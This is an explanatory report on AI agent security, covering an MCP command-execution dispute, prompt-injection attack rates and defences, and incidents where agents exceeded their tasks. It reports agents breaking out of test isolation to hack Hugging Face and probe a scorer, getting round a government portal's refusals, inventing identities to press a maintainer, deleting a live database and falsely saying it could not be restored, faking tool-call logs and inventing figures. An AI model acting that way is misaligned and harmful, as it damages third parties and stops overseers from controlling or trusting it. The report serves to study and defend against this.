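MCP can start a server on the user's computer by running a command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw, because the official toolkits run whatever command an application gives them, even if no MCP server starts. OX, which sells security software, says it ran commands on six companies' live platforms and that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. OX asked Anthropic to restrict the commands the toolkits accept.

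Anthropic declined, telling OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution and state that developers are responsible for securing their code. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers could not each be expected to find and fix a weakness in toolkits they trusted.

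SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* finds merit on both sides. Developers are responsible for what they build, and GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, which shows that developers can add a check. But OX succeeded against so many other products that leaving the check to developers clearly hasn't worked well.

Anthropic's answer makes most sense for someone setting up a server on their own laptop, who can read the command and refuse it. If a public website lets visitors enter the command, the attacker is the one giving permission, so the answer makes little sense there. OX also reports that in Windsurf, a code editor, injected text could run a command without the user doing anything. These are faults in particular applications, but a safer default in the toolkits could have prevented many of them. The 200,000 figure is OX's upper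 estimate of exposure, not a count of break-ins.

The protocol's security guidance requires an application that offers one-click installation of a local server to show the full command and get the user's approval. It recommends running the server in an isolated area but does not require it.

### Who checks what after July 2026

The July specification removed the protocol's sessions, so attackers can no longer hijack them. Akamai, an internet security company, also credits the revision with ending unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication methods. But SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that developers and operators, rather than the protocol, must now keep one user's work separate from another's.

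| What changed | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Each request stands alone | Server developers and network operators | Check every request, not only the first |
| Handles replace sessions | Server developers | Check that a handle belongs to the caller |
| Tasks can outlast a connection | Server developers | Tie each task to a user |
| Servers can supply interactive pages | Host developers | Contain any harmful code in a page |
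| Clients must check who issued a response | Client developers | Reject responses from the wrong authorization server |

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that a handle is dangerous because it is a string in the conversation, where injected text could expose it to an attacker. The attacker could then use it to open someone else's shopping basket if the server did not check who was calling. Model Context Protocol recommends storing each handle with the user's verified identity, but this does not protect a server without authorization, which has no verified identity to compare.

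Even a correct check doesn't stop injected text from leading the user's own agent to misuse the user's basket, because the server still receives the right handle from the right caller. The revision does help operators by requiring web requests to include the tool's name in a header. A network gateway can use the header to block a payment tool without reading the rest of the message, but it would have to read the arguments to tell a normal payment from a fraudulent one.

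### How often injection succeeds

Published success rates range from zero to more than 60 per cent, partly because the tests give attackers different targets and different numbers of attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, participants usually had to make the model take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final message. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

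The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, which real attackers usually don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. But the rates average the attempts of beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models.

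Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a newer model, gives results in three settings. The table shows the results with extended thinking. The safeguards in the first two rows inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second safeguard also blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Scenarios breached, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
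|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, about one attempt in 180 worked without safeguards, but an attacker with 200 attempts breached 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the attacker would have breached about 27 of them (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67), so some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. The attacker had practised on earlier models, and one trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

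The absence of breaches in the browser test is impressive but doesn't rule out a small risk. If attackers could breach 1 per cent of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no breaches about 27 per cent of the time. The safeguards clearly made a large difference, though, reducing the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Mythos 5 from 29.7 per cent to zero.

On a separate benchmark that Anthropic used to compare models, attackers had a 2.0 per cent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5 and a 20.0 per cent chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to such attacks has improved quickly. According to VentureBeat, in February attackers given 200 attempts had a 78.6 per cent success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 when it used a computer through its screen without safeguards.

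Attackers succeed more often when they ask for something close to the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks with fixed goals unrelated to that task and attacks that make the agent do a version of it incorrectly. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and banking tasks, the unrelated attacks worked on the first attempt 0.7 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.8 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The task-related attacks worked on the first attempt 3.4 and 13.7 per cent of the time respectively, and within three attempts 7.5 and 32.4 per cent of the time. A low success rate for unrelated attacks is therefore poor evidence that an agent will resist a subtler change, such as paying the right supplier the wrong amount.

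### What the defences cost

In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) thinks that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The results for Opus 5 support the second claim.

Training can teach a model to ignore instructions in tool results without stopping the agent from doing ordinary work, but the protection may not extend to unfamiliar attacks. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign to resist prompt injection. Attacks with fixed goals succeeded against it only 1.6 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, while those with goals close to the user's task succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time.

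**Filters** are meant to detect injected instructions, and **markings** label outside text so that the model treats it as untrusted. Attackers can adapt to both. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

Filters can also block much legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from under 10 per cent to zero, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Attacks that adapted to their target still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time.

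Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack that would succeed 10 per cent of the time without the filter. Over 10,000 tasks, the filter would prevent about one successful attack but leave about 3,500 more tasks unfinished. Few users would accept that unless attacks were far more common or a single success would be disastrous.

Attacks can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, even when no filter is used. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, completed 77.5 per cent of tasks normally and 62.6 per cent when the material it read contained injected instructions.

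**Narrow permissions** limit what an agent can do once it has been fooled, though they do not make the model harder to fool. The agent adding up invoices could not have created the folder if it had only had permission to read files. The NSA also recommends sending outgoing connections through software that allows only approved addresses, which can remove an attacker's way of getting data out. With these restrictions, the agent will fail at some legitimate tasks or have to ask for more access. If it asks too often, people may start approving requests without reading them.

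**Fixed plans** keep outside text from choosing actions. In designs such as CaMeL, the part of the system that plans tool calls never receives untrusted content. For the courier invoices, the planner would receive only the user's request and write a plan to open each invoice, extract the amount, add up the amounts and report the total. A separate model would read the invoices, but software would accept only an amount from it. The supplier's extra line could not add a call to `create_folder`, because the plan has no such step. *SPA* (2026) applies this approach to agents that save information between requests. It keeps a label on stored data so that a stranger's text saved in a note does not later become a trusted instruction.

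Some tasks require an agent to reveal private data, so forbidding all such disclosure would be too strict. An agent arranging a meeting, for example, has to tell the other person when its user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore counts an injection as a breach only if it lets an attacker learn more than they could by taking part in the task normally. Learning the user's salary would be a breach by this standard, but learning that the user is free on Tuesday would not.

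A fixed plan still can't guarantee a correct answer. If the supplier writes a false amount, the agent will include it in the total. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent must read data to make decisions, so an attacker can influence a decision without the agent mistaking the data for a command. A fake product review could change which printer the agent buys, even if the plan allows it to buy only one.

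*Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that keeping untrusted text separate also makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources. Separation works worst when the user wants the outside text to determine the action, as in "do whatever the plumber's email asks". Such requests are also especially vulnerable when the agent has no fixed plan. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the action open and 13.9 per cent of the time when the user specified the task fully.

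## What happens when an agent goes beyond its task?

An agent can cause harm even if nobody has planted an instruction for it to find. Suppose a user asks how to delete the temporary files in `invoices/tmp`, and the model leaves out half of the path:

```
rm -r invoices
```

In a chat, a command that would delete the folder containing every invoice is only text. Nothing happens unless the user runs it, and they may notice what it would delete first. If an agent with a shell writes the same command, the harness can run it at once, usually deleting the folder in less than a second without moving it to a recycle bin.

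How much the same mistake harms the agent's user depends on the agent's permissions and on whether anyone can reverse the result. An agent that tries to delete the wrong files will get an error if its account can only read them. If the account can write to the firm's shared drive, the agent may delete everyone's invoices, though a backup from the night before would limit the loss to a day's work.

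An error that is rare in any one task can happen often when many agents work quickly. Suppose a model makes a particular mistake once in every 10,000 clean-ups. A person who asks for one clean-up a week would see it about once every 192 years. A company with 5,000 agents that each do one clean-up an hour would see it about 12 times a day.

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. In July 2025, he reported that the agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating the database that its agents use for development from the live one, which protects the live data whatever leads the model to write a command to delete it.

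### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve secret data. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

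The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research study the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

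Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

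OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to investigate the scorer. In both accounts, tasks that agents couldn't solve properly also contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this group. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping.

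Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models didn't know they were hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later examined don't support the claim that the models didn't know. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

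One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. It then carried on after accepting a "GO" from another agent as permission, though that agent had no authority to give it. Other copies of the agent refused to take part under the same pressure.

This account of motive depends on what the agents wrote while they worked. Wijk and colleagues also had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI systems that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, agreed the list of questions with METR, and could remove non-public details from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

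### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI later discovered that another of its agents, assigned to research public medical spending, had broken into an Australian government website in June. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the case as possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

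The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records, deleted data or kept its access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor".

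OpenAI said its models were trying to look up answers and took actions the company did not intend, which explains little about the cause. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more specific, saying that the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way round the refusals.

The delay in reporting the incident was more serious than the known damage. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not notify the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, 83 days after the incident. It sent the email to a public inbox, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason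 Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself.

Early official statements were also incomplete. Marles first said that the agent's contact with three other websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared "entirely normal". Information Age's later timeline, based on documents released on 23 November, includes a failed attempt to get non-public data from that institute. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

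### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem when it tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, in 10 of the 122 runs.

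| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine runs, about a fifth of its total, but those runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models never went beyond the test, but this is weak evidence that they wouldn't. If they had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in each run, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs.

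In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

According to AISI, the agents overstepped partly because they pursued a hard task persistently and nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

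AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world. It stresses that the public doesn't use models under these conditions and that the agents did not break out of their test environment. They acted through internet access AISI had given them.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases show what agents can do, but most don't show how often they do it. Incident reports describe the runs that went wrong and usually omit the number of runs without problems. AISI's figures and Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, carried out after the Hugging Face attack, are exceptions, but neither covers ordinary use.

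OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of this general kind. Dividing the number of organisations by the number of runs would not give an incident rate, because one incident can involve hundreds of agents, several incidents can affect one organisation, and any incidents the review missed would be counted as uneventful runs.

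Public records also depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

OpenAI then published a reporting policy and six more cases on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company warned against using the cases to judge how often such behaviour occurs. Several came from tasks much closer to office work than to a hacking test. In one, agents making a spreadsheet together couldn't open each other's files because of a faulty set-up, so they uploaded the workbook to a public website.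 In another, a model that couldn't obtain some earnings figures invented them.

One of the six reports includes figures on how often models, during long tasks, wrote summaries for their own later use that included instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected this in 2.15 per cent of monitored summaries while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27 per cent while training GPT-6 Astra. The rate fell about eightfold if the monitoring was equally thorough for both, but it measures summaries written in training, not harm to users.

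Even a good investigation may not explain how the behaviour arose. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreement did not cover the effects of training or the planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into such questions could take weeks or months.

### How people supervise agents in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents in ordinary use, including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Over three months, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. These figures are for the 99.9th percentile, so nearly all stretches were shorter. By contrast, some of the agents at Hugging Face worked for days on tasks they couldn't solve.

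The time rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that people were also choosing to give the agent more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, staff may know the agent's weaknesses better than most customers do.

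These figures measure how people supervise agents, not how often agents exceed their instructions. A session without an intervention may have gone well, or the user may have missed a mistake. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. In that many sessions, an accident that happened once in 10,000 sessions would occur about 40 times, but few users would see one.

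### Permissions and isolation

Narrow permissions limit the damage from both an agent's own mistakes and injected text, but they are less reliable when an agent can acquire more access. OpenAI's agents found other people's credentials on the public internet and used them at Hugging Face. The model looking for earnings figures also used an access key it had found and was not authorised to use. A list of the permissions developers gave these agents would not have included everything they could reach.

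Limits on the agent's own accounts also do little to protect other people's websites. Nobody had given the agent that entered the Medicare portal an account there, but it needed internet access to find public statistics. Its developer could have restricted it to certain websites or to reading pages, but it might then have missed useful sources. The portal's owner needed to fix the weakness anyway, because a person could also have used it.

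A single shared service can undermine an agent's isolation. OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet but left them connected to a service for installing software. The agents used that connection to communicate and to get out of their isolated environment. OpenAI is now building separate test environments and more barriers between them and the internet, so that a failure in one place doesn't expose everything else.

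Keeping agents within their tasks takes money and time. OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security and safety work, and reported significant costs and research delays. AISI had kept the internet open to test realistically what models can do. It now plans to restrict network access more precisely and to require a reason for granting it. For ordinary users, isolation is a smaller inconvenience, such as having to download a missing software library for a coding agent that can't.

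### Approval and its costs

The open-source maintainer who rejected the malicious code shows how valuable a careful human check can be. But if an agent takes 300 actions and its user spends ten seconds checking each one, the checks take 50 minutes.

Frequent requests can also lead to what security specialists call approval fatigue, when people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without any approval requests in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some of them watch it work instead of approving each step. These findings are only indirect evidence of fatigue. People may give up step-by-step approval because they are tired of the requests or because they have good reason to trust the agent, and neither finding measures how carefully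 they read the requests they do approve.

According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's researchers argue against rules that require approval for every action, because they would add friction without making people safer. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the argument is sound where people approve requests without reading them. It is weaker for rare actions with permanent effects. A user can reasonably let an agent edit a draft without approval but want to check an email before it is sent.

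Software can do some of the checking. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran these tests after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the results may overstate how well these safeguards would handle an unfamiliar problem. They still show that OpenAI had useful safeguards it had not applied to ExploitGym.

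### Undoing actions and keeping logs

Backups, recycle bins and drafts let people correct an agent's mistake afterwards. They take up storage and can cause delays, as when an agent has to leave an urgent email as a draft until someone returns from lunch. The agent also shouldn't be able to delete the backups, or one bad command could remove both the files and their backups.

The disclosure of private data can't be reliably reversed, so actions that could disclose it need a check beforehand. After agents uploaded a workbook to a public website, deleting it would not have removed any copies that other people had downloaded. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it could not make anyone forget the data.

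Logs help people find out what happened and repair it if someone reads them. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that finding was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

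Agents may also tamper with the logs. Wijk and colleagues found false records of tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The cases they noticed were small tests, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Still, a log is more trustworthy if the agent cannot change the software that writes it.

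Searching logs for past incidents can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data, using about 7,000 specialised processors. Monitoring agents while they work also uses computing power, but it can stop an attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.
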